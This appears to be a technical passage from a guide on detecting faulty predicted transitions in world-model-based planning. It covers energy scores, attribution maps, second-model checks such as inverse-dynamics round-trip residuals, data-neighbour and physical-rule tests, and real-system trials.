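SAGE first trains an encoder that turns each state into a list of numbers, its latent state, from which later states are easy to predict. A second network then learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Both learn from recorded data. The energy of a planned transition is the distance between this network's prediction and the next state in the plan:

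eₖ = ‖f(zₖ, aₖ) − zₖ₊₁‖,

where zₖ is the latent state, aₖ the action and f the second network. If the planner generates only states, an inverse-dynamics model supplies the actions. A high energy means that the action probably would not lead to the state in the plan.

In the main experiments, the planner generated 50 candidates of 32 steps at each decision. SAGE averaged the energy over the first 10 steps of each candidate and discarded the 20% of candidates with the highest averages. From the rest, it chose the one with the highest predicted return minus 0.1 times its average energy. The agent took the first action of that plan and then planned again. SAGE increased computing time by 6.8%.

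Unlike the attribution maps, SAGE's energies passed a test with known faults. Lu and colleagues took recorded trajectories and shuffled the actions within a short window, so that they no longer matched the states. They measured how often a randomly chosen step inside the window had a higher energy than one outside it. It did so 98% of the time in locomotion and kitchen tasks, 99% in Maze2D and 94% in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks through a maze.

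These results are strong, but the faults were artificial. The test paired real states with wrong actions, while a diffusion planner may generate states that no action could reach. A search for high returns may also find impossible transitions that SAGE gives a low energy. In an informal test with 500 candidates per decision, the original planner sometimes chose plans that crossed walls or left the maze, and SAGE suppressed these failures. This suggests that the energies also detect faults in selected plans, but the evidence is a picture of 100 trajectories rather than a count of failures.

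Another test compared how well SAGE and simpler one-step models tell real transitions from shuffled ones. In Maze2D, a linear model did almost as well as SAGE, scoring 0.991 against 0.993, where 0.5 is chance. In the kitchen, where the state is more complex, the linear model scored 0.834 and SAGE 0.987.

Across 18 tasks, SAGE raised the average normalised score from 95.59 to 97.69, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.42 to 2.78 for the gain.

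| Tasks | Original planner | With SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 82.9 | 84.4 |
| Kitchen | 81.8 | 85.6 |
| AntMaze | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| Maze2D | 161.6 | 163.1 |

The gain in Maze2D was not statistically significant, partly because the original planner already scored close to the best possible on the two smaller mazes. Even without SAGE, that planner did better on locomotion than Diffuser with the gap predictor, which averaged 81.2.

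The average energy over the first steps is useful for choosing a plan, but the separate energies are better for finding a fault, because averaging dilutes an error at one step, just as smoothing dilutes a jump. Lu and colleagues found that performance could fall when they averaged over 20 steps or more, and they suggest this dilution as one reason. With a 10-step average, SAGE also misses any fault from step 11 onwards, although a false gain there can still determine which plan the agent starts to follow.

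### Where gradient attributions go wrong

When a single network scores the whole plan, most attribution maps rely on gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one input changed slightly, which can differ greatly from how much that input contributed. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), a study of time-series explanations, describes one cause as saturation, where a feature matters a great deal overall but has a small local gradient.

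Suppose a network gives a plan the score min(1, a + b), where a is 1 if the cup appears to be in the gripper at step 8, and b is 1 if it appears to be there at step 9. When both are 1, the plan scores 1. A slight change to a or b leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero. Setting just one of them to zero also leaves the score at 1, because the other is enough. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give this as a weakness of setting inputs to zero one at a time.

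Integrated gradients solve this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a reference input x′ to the real input x:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). In the example, with a reference of zero, the score rises along the first half of the path and then stays at 1, so each sign of success gets an attribution of ½.

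Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) point out in *TIMING* that the path can pass through inputs unlike anything in the training data, where gradients may be meaningless. With a reference of zero, the path for a maze plan consists of shrunken copies of the route, which cross different walls. Their method keeps randomly chosen segments of the original sequence unchanged along the path, so the intermediate inputs stay closer to real ones.

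A step's attribution may also depend on what comes after it. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) found this in models that predict organ failure in hospital patients. Some attribution maps for a given time included the influence of later measurements, and others were empty for all earlier times. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer differences of predictions to integrated gradients partly because a difference uses only the steps up to the one being scored.

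An accurate network can still produce a poor attribution map. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) used artificial data with known important parts and networks that classified more than 95% of cases correctly. Most combinations of network and attribution method failed to identify importance over time. In some datasets, the maps found the right time step but not the right feature within it. That error would matter less to an engineer who only needs the step.

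### Checking a map by deleting steps

When the correct attributions are unknown, researchers usually check an attribution map by deletion. They remove the inputs with the highest attributions first and record how the output changes, then start again from the lowest. If the map is good, removing the highest inputs first should degrade the output more. The degradation score is the average difference between the two outputs as the deletions proceed. For a network that outputs probabilities, it lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better.

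Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, tested this check. They built series of 150 time steps, hid a pattern of 30 or 60 steps in each, and trained networks to tell two versions of the pattern apart. Because they knew where the pattern was, they could compare the degradation score with the map's real accuracy. The two correlated only weakly, and the class with the better degradation score often had the less accurate maps. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) had already found such differences between classes on other datasets, and attributed them to biases the classifiers had learned.

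Deleting many inputs together adds another error, because positive and negative effects can cancel, as they can when the halving algorithm swaps a whole block. A map that correctly ranks such inputs first then looks useless. Jang and colleagues instead remove inputs one at a time and add up the absolute changes. They compared the two measures on a network that predicts deaths in hospital. After the usual deletion of 10% of the inputs, the network kept 97.4% of its predictions when integrated gradients chose the inputs and 93.0% when a newer method, Extrmask, did, so Extrmask looked better. On the cumulative measure, integrated gradients looked better, scoring 0.342 to Extrmask's 0.204. The cumulative measure also has a weakness, because a method can inflate its score by alternating positive and negative inputs.

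Deleting a state from a plan is especially awkward. Setting one state of a maze plan to zero puts the agent at a fixed point for one step, which creates two new impossible transitions. The predicted restoration gap might then rise even if the deleted state was the faulty one. Replacing the step with a real transition avoids this problem where a simulator is available.

A deletion test also shows only that the network relies on a step. An accurate attribution map will highlight a wall crossing that the return network wrongly rewards, but it will highlight a genuine success just as readily. An engineer can measure whether a map finds faults by planting faults in plans known to work, as SAGE's shuffling test did, and counting how often the altered step ranks first. In a 384-step plan with one altered step, a random ranking would put that step first about 0.3% of the time.

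## Checking a suspect step with a second model

When a step has a large jump or a high energy, the engineer has to check whether the model is wrong there. Replacing the step with a real transition would show this, but often no simulator can start from the suspect state. A second learned model usually can, and it takes little compute to run. The table lists five ways to use one.

| Check | Input | Output | Compared with |
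|---|---|---|---|
| One-step model | State before the jump, planned action | Next state and reward | The plan's next state and reward |
| Ensemble | The same, given to several models | Several next states | Each other |
| Backward model | State after the jump, planned action | Previous state | The plan's state before the jump |
| Multi-step model | An earlier state and all the actions since | State after the jump | Predictions from other starting points |
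| Inverse-dynamics model | States before and after the jump | An action | The planned action |

### Predicting the step again

The simplest check is to train another one-step model and run it from ŝₜ, the state before the jump. If it predicts a reward r̃ and a next state s̃, the estimated false gain is

(r̂ₜ − r̃) + γ[V(ŝₜ₊₁) − V(s̃)].

Checking a step with a second model uses the exact comparison from earlier, with the second model in place of the environment. In the wall example, a second model that includes the wall predicts a reward of −1 and no movement at step 3. With the best real value as the baseline, the difference is 0 + (18 − 6) = 12, which is the false gain found before. The two models agree at the other steps.

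The second model has to restart from the plan's own state at each step. If it ran the whole plan from the beginning, its route would diverge from the planner's at the wall, and all the later steps would look wrong too. Even with restarts, the first disagreement is more trustworthy than later ones, because after a fault the imagined rollout may be in a state that no agent has visited, where the second model's predictions are unreliable too.

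An ensemble is a group of models that differ in their random starting weights or in the sample of data they learned from. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce, so their spread is a measure of uncertainty, but it can also be misleading late in a plan. *Any-step Dynamics Model Improves Future Predictions for Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that ensemble members drift apart in long rollouts even when the actions come from the policy that collected the data. Each member accumulates its own errors, so they disagree even though the real trajectory stays where data are plentiful. Restarting every member from the same state removes this effect.

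Agreement within an ensemble is weaker evidence than disagreement. Lyu, Li and Lu (2022), in *Double Check Your State Before Trusting It*, warn that models trained on identical data can all make the same wrong prediction with little variance. They trained agents to control a simulated robot hand, using recorded data plus a fifth of the transitions their models imagined. On four datasets, they compared selecting the fifth with the smallest ensemble variance with selecting a fifth at random. Selecting by variance gave better scores on two datasets and slightly worse scores on the other two, but none of the differences was much larger than the variation between training runs.

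### Running the step backwards

Lyu and colleagues' own filter did better than both on all four datasets. It uses a backward model, which predicts the previous state from the next state and the action. The forward model predicts ŝₜ₊₁ from sₜ, the backward model predicts s̃ₜ from ŝₜ₊₁, and the filter keeps the 20% of transitions for which s̃ₜ is closest to sₜ.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a square world that has a danger zone in the middle. An episode ends when the agent enters the zone, so their 10,000 steps of random play contained no transitions there. The forward model still generated many states inside the zone, and the backward model generated states both inside it and outside the square. When they kept only the transitions on which the two models' predictions agreed, no such states remained. Across 12 robot-hand datasets, adding this filter to forward and backward rollouts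 raised the total score from 529.2 to 607.0.

These scores show that the filter helped agents learn, which is indirect evidence that it removes faulty transitions. The filter ranks transitions against each other and keeps the best fifth, so it would discard four fifths of even a perfect batch. To judge a single suspect step, an engineer would need a threshold calibrated on ordinary steps, as with jumps in predicted return.

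A backward model can also be inaccurate when different states lead to the same next state. Suppose an agent stands in front of a wall and its last action was "forward". It may have just stepped there, or it may have already been there and bumped into the wall. Both previous states are consistent with the agent's current state and last action, so the backward model can give a correct transition a large error.

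### Comparing short and long predictions

Lin and colleagues avoid the need for several models by training one network to predict the same state from different starting points. Given a state and the next k actions, it predicts the state k steps later directly, for any k up to a limit m. To check a state in the plan, the engineer predicts it from one step back, two steps back and so on, and measures the spread:

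u = ‖ (1/m) Σₖ (σₖ² + μₖ²) − μ̄² ‖₁.

Here μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation that the network predicts from k steps back, μ̄ is the average of the means, and the bars denote a sum over all the numbers that describe the state. Lin and colleagues also average over the histories that could have led to the state.

In the wall example, let m = 3 and suppose the network predicts no randomness. The one-step prediction for step 3 puts the agent at position 3, behind the wall, while the two longer predictions leave it at position 2. The spread is (9 + 4 + 4)/3 − (7/3)² = 0.22. If all three predictions put the agent at position 3, the spread is zero and does not reveal the fault.

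The spread would remain high for a few steps after the fault, because some predictions still start before the wall. With a limit of m, a single fault can raise the spread for m steps in a row, so an engineer should suspect the first of those steps.

Lin and colleagues compared the spread with the model's real error on two simulated walking and hopping tasks and found a correlation of 0.98 on both, higher than for an ensemble. The samples came from random actions, the trained policy and the policy behind the data. A score that mainly separated random actions from trained ones could also have a high correlation, so the result may overstate how well the spread ranks the steps of a single plan. The formula also includes the randomness that the network predicts, so random gusts of wind would raise the spread even if the network modelled them correctly. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their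 key assumption, that the spread limits the true error, has no theoretical guarantee. A later version, *ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), computes the spread in parallel, which makes it faster for long rollouts.

### Reading the action back

An inverse-dynamics model infers the action from two consecutive states. If a plan's action is "left" but its predicted states show the agent moving right, the inferred action will not match the planned one.

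*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) builds this check into planning. A cost based only on the final predicted state does not account for whether the transitions leading to it are possible, so ACID adds the mismatch between inferred and planned actions at each step, with a weight that adapts to the scale of the cost. This improved planning with four world models on six tasks, including handling rigid and soft objects and finding a route from camera images. It also matched the original planner's accuracy with much less computation.

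The check would probably miss the fault in the wall example, because the agent moves one position forward in the predicted states at step 3 and the planned action was "forward". The check would find a mismatch only if the inverse-dynamics model had learned that no action leads through the wall. It is better suited to predictions in which the agent moves too far, too little or in the wrong direction for the planned action.

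### How a longer search loses working plans

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, a study from November 2026, gives the most detailed evidence on inverse-dynamics checks in optimised plans. It used published world models and ran CEM for 30 iterations of 300 samples each. Each plan had 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the models predicted one latent state per block. The study executed the current plan after every iteration to show when the search found a working plan and whether it later lost it.

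The clearest case was Wall, a benchmark in which an agent goes from one room to another through a door. With a world model called DINO-WM, the success rate on 148 problems peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. With a world model called LeWM, the success rate fell less, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

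The study calls a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but it fails to do so when executed. A planner's adversarial rate is the share of problems on which its final plan fails, among those it solved at some iteration. The rate was 52% on Wall, 16% on Cube and 7% on TwoRoom. Limiting the actions to the range in the training data reduced the rate on Wall to 37%, but did not change it on Cube, where only 3% of the actions were out of range.

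The study tested whether the engineer could recognise an adversarial plan from the prediction itself. It used problems that CEM had already solved, where each later plan either still worked or had turned adversarial. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a score ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

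| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best other novelty score | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Best score based on the size of the actions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

None of these separates the plans reliably. The planner chose its actions to make the predicted final state look like the goal, and in nearly all the adversarial plans that state was as close to the training data as a real image would be. The engineer therefore has to check whether the planned actions could have produced the change from one state to the next, not only whether each predicted state looks normal.

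### Why only the sum of five actions can be recovered

ACID compares single actions, which works if the model predicts a state after every action. These world models predict one state for every five actions. On tasks such as Wall, where each action moves the agent by a certain amount, any two blocks of five actions with the same sum lead from the same start to the same place unless something is in the way. The start and end states then determine the sum of the actions but not the individual actions.

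For a block a of k actions and an inferred block g, the squared error splits into two parts:

‖g − a‖² = (1/k)‖s(g) − s(a)‖² + ‖g⊥ − a⊥‖²,

where s adds up the actions in a block and ⊥ subtracts the block's average from each action. Take movement along a line and a planned block of (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). An inverse-dynamics model that sees a total movement of 2 has no way to tell how it was divided, so it might infer 0.4 for every action. The sums agree and the first part is zero, but the second part is 2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4² = 1.2. A check on single actions would penalise this plan although nothing is wrong with it.

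On TwoRoom, a small network recovered the sums well, explaining 96% of their variance on held-out data. A network trained to recover the individual actions did no better than guessing their average. Making this second network more than twenty times as large and training it three times as long barely helped.

The study therefore compares only the sums, in what it calls the round-trip check. For a plan of H blocks, the residual is

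r(a) = (1/H) Σₜ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²,

where ẑₜ is a predicted latent state and g now infers the sum of a block. The planner minimises the predicted cost plus β · (σ(ĉ)/σ(r)) · r(a), where σ(ĉ) and σ(r) are the standard deviations of the predicted cost and the residual over the current candidates. Dividing one by the other puts the two terms on the same scale, so only β needs tuning.

The penalty only has to be larger for the best adversarial plan than for the best working plan, by more than the difference in their predicted returns. It doesn't have to identify every adversarial plan.

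### What the check repaired

The table gives the success of plans executed without replanning.

| Planner | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM after 30 iterations | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| CEM stopped at its best iteration | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| CEM with a check on single actions | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| CEM with the round-trip check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

On Wall, the study also tested a penalty based on disagreement among an ensemble of five predictors. It reached 0.61, better than CEM alone but well below the round-trip check. The round-trip check reduced the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 10% and added at most 3.1% to planning time. With another world model, JEPA-WM, it raised MPPI's success on Wall from 0.56 to 0.94.

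The check helped less when the agent could replan. With it, success rose from 0.70 to 0.81 on Cube, but only from 0.88 to 0.89 on Wall. The standard procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, before CEM's plans get worse.

Planners that seldom lose working plans gained nothing significant, and some did worse.

| Planner and task | World model | Success alone | Success with the check | Adversarial rate |
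|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM on PointMaze | DINO-WM | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0% |
| CEM on PushT | DINO-WM | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0% |
| CEM on PushT | JEPA-WM | 0.67 | 0.52 | 6% |
| CEM on PushT | LeWM | 0.82 | 0.81 | 8% |
| MPPI on TwoRoom | LeWM | 0.86 | 0.80 | 7% |

In PushT, the task of pushing a T-shaped block, contact matters and the effects of actions may not simply add up. The study recommends measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 problems first and adding the check only if the rate is high. It tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven had adversarial rates between 14% and 68%, and the check raised success in all seven, significantly in five. One of the smallest gains was on Reacher, where success rose from 0.37 to 0.41. Reacher's actions are joint torques, so they do not add up to a movement.

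A long search can probably exploit the check too. With the check, CEM's success on Wall fell from 0.76 to 0.65 when it ran for 60 iterations instead of 30. Cube showed no similar drop, and success there was 0.82 after 60 iterations. As with the attribution maps, an engineer should diagnose a plan from a long search with a second inverse-dynamics model that the planner has not used.

The check computes a residual for every block, but the planner uses only their average, and the study's experiments measured only whether whole plans succeeded. An engineer could keep the five residuals separate and look for the largest, which would at best narrow the fault down to five actions. Nobody has done the most important test for finding a faulty transition, which is to count how often the largest residual falls on a block with a known fault.

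### The labels behind the Wall failures

The study traced the failures on Wall to an error in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the position labels stored with the images change by only one. The world model learned both movements with a normal error on held-out data, so it predicted changes in position that were half the true size. The planner therefore chose actions that were too large.

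To confirm the cause, the study fine-tuned the world model on corrected labels. Without any check, CEM's success then rose to 0.82 and its adversarial rate fell to 5%. In a comparison on 50 problems, success was 0.42 after fine-tuning on the original labels and 0.84 after fine-tuning on the corrected ones, so the improvement came from the correction rather than the extra training.

The inverse-dynamics model helped, even though it learned from the same recordings, because the round-trip check measures whether a plan's block sums fit the movement in its own predicted states. In the adversarial plans, some did not. The ensemble's predictors probably learned the same wrong rate from the labels, so their disagreement would show little of this error.

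The largest residual on Wall could not have pointed to a single faulty transition, because the labels halve the effect of every action and the false gain comes from an error spread across the plan. High residuals in all the blocks would instead suggest a fault in the data or the model as a whole.

### Actions hidden in the predicted states

A small residual can also be misleading. The world model takes the planned action as input, so its predicted state may contain traces of that action that a real state would not. An inverse-dynamics model that has learned to use these traces will recover the action even if the predicted movement is wrong.

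In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one inverse-dynamics model on real transitions and another on transitions predicted by the world model, then measured the error of each on both kinds. If the inverse-dynamics model trained on predictions has a low error on predictions but a high error on real transitions, the world model is encoding actions in a way that the environment does not.

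They deliberately produced this effect by training world models to make the action easy to recover from the models' predictions. For comparison, they trained other models to make the action easy to recover from real transitions. Each error in the table comes from an inverse-dynamics model trained and tested on the same kind of transition.

| Task | Extra training | Error, real transitions | Error, predicted transitions | Planning success |
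|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 87% |
| TwoRoom | On predicted transitions | 0.79 | 0.08 | 94% |
| Cube | None | 0.37 | 0.37 | 74% |
| Cube | On predicted transitions | 0.34 | 0.11 | 78% |
| Cube | On real transitions | 0.16 | 0.15 | 84% |

On TwoRoom, the extra training on predictions reduced the error in recovering actions from predicted transitions by 90%, while actions were hardly easier to recover from real transitions than before. The predicted states therefore contained information about the actions that real states lack. Planning success still rose, but this extra information would make a check based on such an inverse-dynamics model almost useless.

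The remedy is to train the inverse-dynamics model only on real transitions, as the round-trip study did. *FICReg*, a method for training world models, does the same, then freezes the inverse-dynamics model before using it to check predictions. Training it together with the world model could let the two adapt to each other and learn shortcuts.

Chen and colleagues found that the error on real transitions is also useful for choosing a world model. On Cube, its rank correlation with planning success was 0.81, compared with 0.50 for ordinary prediction error. But this error describes a whole model, so it can't show which step of a plan is wrong.

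### Plans that include an imagined future

World action models generate a robot's next actions and predict what its camera will see. Some do both at once, while others predict the images first and then use an inverse-dynamics model to infer the actions from them. Inferring the actions again with that same model would prove nothing, because it produced them.

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, measured action-state consistency by executing the planned actions and comparing the predicted observation with the real one. The score was exp(−0.1 · d), where d is the squared distance between the two observations' latent representations. Episodes with higher scores were more likely to succeed. A classifier based on the score had an AUROC of 0.77 for the Cosmos-Policy model and 0.88 for the LingBot-VA model. These figures are somewhat inflated because they cover only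 tasks in which successful episodes had the higher average score.

On other tasks, such as turning on a tap, failures sometimes scored higher than successes because the robot had stalled and the model correctly predicted a still scene. Ruan and colleagues call this background collapse. Low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that a step is sound when nothing moves, so an engineer comparing the steps of a plan should also check how much the scene changes in each one.

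This score requires execution, so Ruan and colleagues also tried a substitute that doesn't. The model generates eight candidate futures, and the robot follows the one closest to their average. Success rose from 66.6% to 67.3% on RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks, and from 90.2% to 93.0% on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of tasks for two-armed robots. With 1,200 and about 500 trials per method, respectively, both gains could be due to chance. The substitute also has the same weakness as an ensemble, because an error common to all eight candidates becomes part of the average.

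Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Illusion*, used an inverse-dynamics model to compare each candidate's actions with the movement in its own imagined future. In 50 episodes across ten tasks, choosing among four candidates by this agreement alone raised success from 6% to 16%. Choosing by a separate model's estimate of task progress gave 20%, and combining both with a check that the actions were physically reasonable gave 24%. A single episode changes the success rate by two percentage points, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Ahmed and colleagues also stress that a candidate's actions can agree with its imagined future even if that future won't happen.

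### Errors that all the models share

All five checks depend on what the second model has learned, usually from the same recordings as the planner's model. If no recording shows an agent touching the wall, and a step forward moves the agent by one position everywhere else, then a second one-step model, every member of an ensemble, a backward model and a multi-step model may all extend this pattern through the wall. An inverse-dynamics model will also infer "forward" from the predicted movement, so the faulty step would pass all five checks.

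Adding more models does not help much if their errors are correlated. Suppose each member of an ensemble has an error with standard deviation 1, and 90% of the variance is shared by all members. Their predictions then vary around their mean with a standard deviation of √0.1, or about 0.32, so an error estimated from this spread would be about a third of its real size. A larger ensemble would measure the spread more precisely but would not reveal the shared error.

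If the planner penalises disagreement between ensemble members during its search, it discards false gains on which they differ but keeps those on which they agree. The penalty can therefore raise the risk of failure.

The checks are more useful when the second model differs from the first in more than its random seed. It might take a different input, as the inverse-dynamics model on Wall did, or learn from different data, such as recordings an engineer sets aside for it. Separate recordings would help with errors that come from chance gaps in one model's data, but not with errors that come from a wall missing from every recording.

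## Checking a suspect step against data, known rules and the real system

Models trained on the same recordings can share a mistake, so an engineer may need evidence that doesn't come from another trained model. The engineer can look for a similar step in the recordings, check whether a known rule forbids the suspect step, or try it on the real system.

### Looking for similar recorded steps

A nearest-neighbour check searches the recordings for the k transitions whose states and actions are closest to the suspect ones, ŝₜ and aₜ. The engineer then compares their outcomes with the model's prediction. In the wall example, suppose the recordings contain five cases in which an agent in front of the wall tried to step forward and stayed where it was, but the model predicts that it moves one position. A model can be wrong about a step even when the data include the correct outcome, because training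 reduces the average error and five cases among thousands hardly affect it.

The neighbours start from slightly different states, so it is better to compare changes than final positions. If neighbour i earned reward rᵢ and went from sᵢ to sᵢ′, the estimated false gain is

r̂ₜ + γV(ŝₜ₊₁) − (1/k) Σᵢ [rᵢ + γV(ŝₜ + sᵢ′ − sᵢ)].

In the example, using the best real value as the baseline gives (−1 + 18) − (−1 + 6) = 12, the same false gain as before. Adding a change to a state makes sense for positions and speeds, but may not for latent states.

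The result depends on how the engineer measures closeness. Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) point out in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that plain coordinates give the "air distance", which is short between two places on opposite sides of a wall. In the wall example, the positions just before and just after the agent's position are equally close to it, and a step forward succeeds from both. If three of the five neighbours came from those positions, the average movement would be 0.6 and the fault would look much smaller.

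Tennenholtz and Mannor instead measure how much the predicted next state changes along the best path between two latent points. In a simulated building with four rooms, this measure came closer to the distance an agent would have to walk. They then penalised agents for straying from the data. Agents trained on recordings of a partly trained walking robot scored 1,269 with this measure, 312 with straight-line latent distance and 518 with an ensemble penalty. On one set of hopping data, the measure scored lowest, at 574, against 815 for straight-line distance and 1,063 for the ensemble. The measure comes from a learned model, so it may share that model's mistakes.

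*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) measures how far a predicted state is from the goal with a simpler method. It links each recorded observation to its close neighbours and uses the shortest route through these links as the distance. An engineer could use the same routes to look for neighbours of a suspect state.

If the nearest recording is some distance away, the engineer needs to know how much the model's error could have grown in between. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) bounds the error at a new point by the error at a recorded point plus L times the distance between them, where L is the fastest rate at which the error can change. L may be small in open space. At the missing wall, the error grows from zero to one position over a distance of one position, so L is at least 1. The bound is then at least a full step when the nearest recording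 is one position away, which is too large to be useful.

*Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) uses the same constant to bound how much distance to the data can underestimate the true error. In its one-dimensional examples, ensemble uncertainty was sometimes lowest away from the data, which could steer a planner designed to avoid uncertain steps toward those points.

### When the data contain no similar step

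A step without close neighbours may still be correct. The lack of neighbours means only that the data can't confirm the prediction. For example, a model that has learned how a robot crosses ten rooms may accurately predict its movements in an eleventh.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) builds this distinction into a method for training agents from recordings. It defines a state and action as known if the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the truth is guaranteed to be at most α. All other state-action pairs are unknown, even those the model happens to predict correctly. When an imagined rollout reaches an unknown pair, it moves to a state called HALT, where it stays and receives a penalty at every later step. A plan therefore can't gain from anything predicted after an unknown pair.

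Halting limits how much a policy's predicted return can exceed its real return. If rewards lie between −R and R, the penalty is R and the model has the right starting states, the excess is at most 2γRα/(1 − γ)². Like the simulation lemma's bound, this bound grows with the square of the effective horizon. With R = 1 and α = 0.01, the bound is 1.8 at γ = 0.9 and 198 at γ = 0.99, where returns range only from −100 to 100.

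The guarantee also requires a test that correctly identifies known steps. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues trained four networks and called a step unknown if any two predictions differed by more than a chosen threshold. Like any ensemble check, it misses errors that all four networks share. It still worked well on standard simulated robots, where the return predicted with halting never substantially exceeded the real return.

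More recent work checks whether the predicted states themselves are unfamiliar. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, trained on the same images as the world model. The autoencoder reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. During planning, each predicted state's reconstruction error is multiplied by a weight w and added to the objective that the planner minimizes. The table gives the final distance from the goal, averaged over five scenes per task, so lower is better.

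| Task | No penalty | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing grains | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.388 |
| Pushing rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.297 |
| Moving cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 6.109 |

The penalty helped most with cloth. The best weight differed between tasks, and a weight of 0.125 was worse than no penalty for grains. Five scenes are too few to be sure of the smaller differences. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the method is biased against unseen states, so it may reject a good plan because nobody has recorded anything like it.

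Each predicted state has its own reconstruction error, so an engineer can see where a plan reaches states unlike the training data. But if a plan takes the agent through a wall, the place behind the wall may be familiar from recordings of agents that came through the door, even though the step through the wall is impossible. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, distance to the training data failed to separate bad plans from good ones for a similar reason.

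### Rules that a single transition can break

An engineer often knows facts about the environment that the model had to learn from examples, and can turn each fact into a pass/fail test of a single predicted transition.

| Rule | Test on one transition |
|---|---|
| Walls | The line from the old position to the new one crosses no wall on the map |
| Speed limit | The distance moved is at most the top speed times the length of the step |
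| Contact | A resting object starts to move only if something touches it |
| Energy | Total energy rises by no more than the work done by the motors |
| Reward logic | The predicted reward equals the one the task's rules give for these states and this action |

If the rule is true and the engineer has read the states correctly, one clear violation proves that the predicted transition is impossible. This holds even if no recording is nearby and every model makes the same prediction. The wall rule would show that step 3 of the example is impossible, as long as the map includes the wall.

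The test has to match how the model predicts. In the example, the wall lies between two free positions, so checking only that the new position is free would miss the fault. If the model predicts one state for every five actions, the straight line between two states may cut the corner of a wall that the agent walks around, and a test of that line would give a false alarm. Small prediction errors can also break a rule, so each test needs some tolerance. The engineer can set this tolerance by running the test on recorded transitions, which all obey the true rules apart from measurement error.

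Some rules can be checked with very little information. If a ball falls from rest at a height of 1 metre and the model predicts that it bounces off a fixed floor to 1.2 metres, the ball's predicted energy has risen by 20% with no motor to supply the increase. The ball's mass cancels out, so the engineer doesn't need to know it.

Passing these tests is much weaker evidence than failing one. Step 3 passes the speed test because the agent moves one position, as usual. The prediction that the locked door opens passes every test in the table, because no rule about walls, speed or energy prevents a door from opening. A model that predicts that a block slides 10 centimetres instead of 5 may also break no rule. A violation also doesn't show that the step raised the predicted return. If a robot's elbow passes slightly through the edge of a table, the plan's score may not change, so the engineer still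 has to correct the step and recompute the return.

Many learned models don't represent positions or objects explicitly. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) notes that such a model offers no separate collision check, because it represents an obstacle only by predicting that the robot won't move into it. If the model misses a wall, the planner has no other way to detect the collision. An engineer could train a decoder to recover positions from the latent states, but a decoder error could make a correct transition appear to break a rule.

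When nobody has written down the rules, a program can try to learn them. *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model as the world model for an agent in Mars, a game similar to Minecraft with altered rules. The model predicted whether each action would succeed. A language model also proposed rules based on real transitions and wrote them as short Python functions. One rule is that making an item fails unless a table is nearby. If a rule applies and contradicts the world model's prediction, the rule's result replaces it.

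As the agent gained experience, the rules went from correcting none of the world model's wrong predictions to correcting 92.3% of them, and the agent's average reward rose from 3.6 to 6.7. The 92.3% doesn't account for correct predictions that the rules may have made wrong. A learned rule is also weaker evidence than a known one, because it may generalise wrongly from a few cases. In each of the three versions of the game that changed two kinds of rule at once, at least one other language-model agent earned a higher reward. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their rules suit specific mechanics and can't fully capture more complex ones.

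### Trying the suspect step

The most direct check is to bring the real system to the state before the jump, carry out the planned action and compare the result with the prediction. If the steps before the jump are correct, the agent can reach that state by following the plan. In the wall example, it takes two steps forward and then tries the third. If the agent isn't where the model predicted after two steps, the engineer should check those steps first.

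The engineer computes r + γV(s′) for each trial, averages over the trials and subtracts the result from the predicted r̂ₜ + γV(ŝₜ₊₁). One trial is enough in a deterministic environment, but a random one requires more trials the more r + γV(s′) varies. If its standard deviation is 5, the average of 25 trials has a standard error of 5/√25 = 1, so a false gain of 2 would barely be distinguishable from noise.

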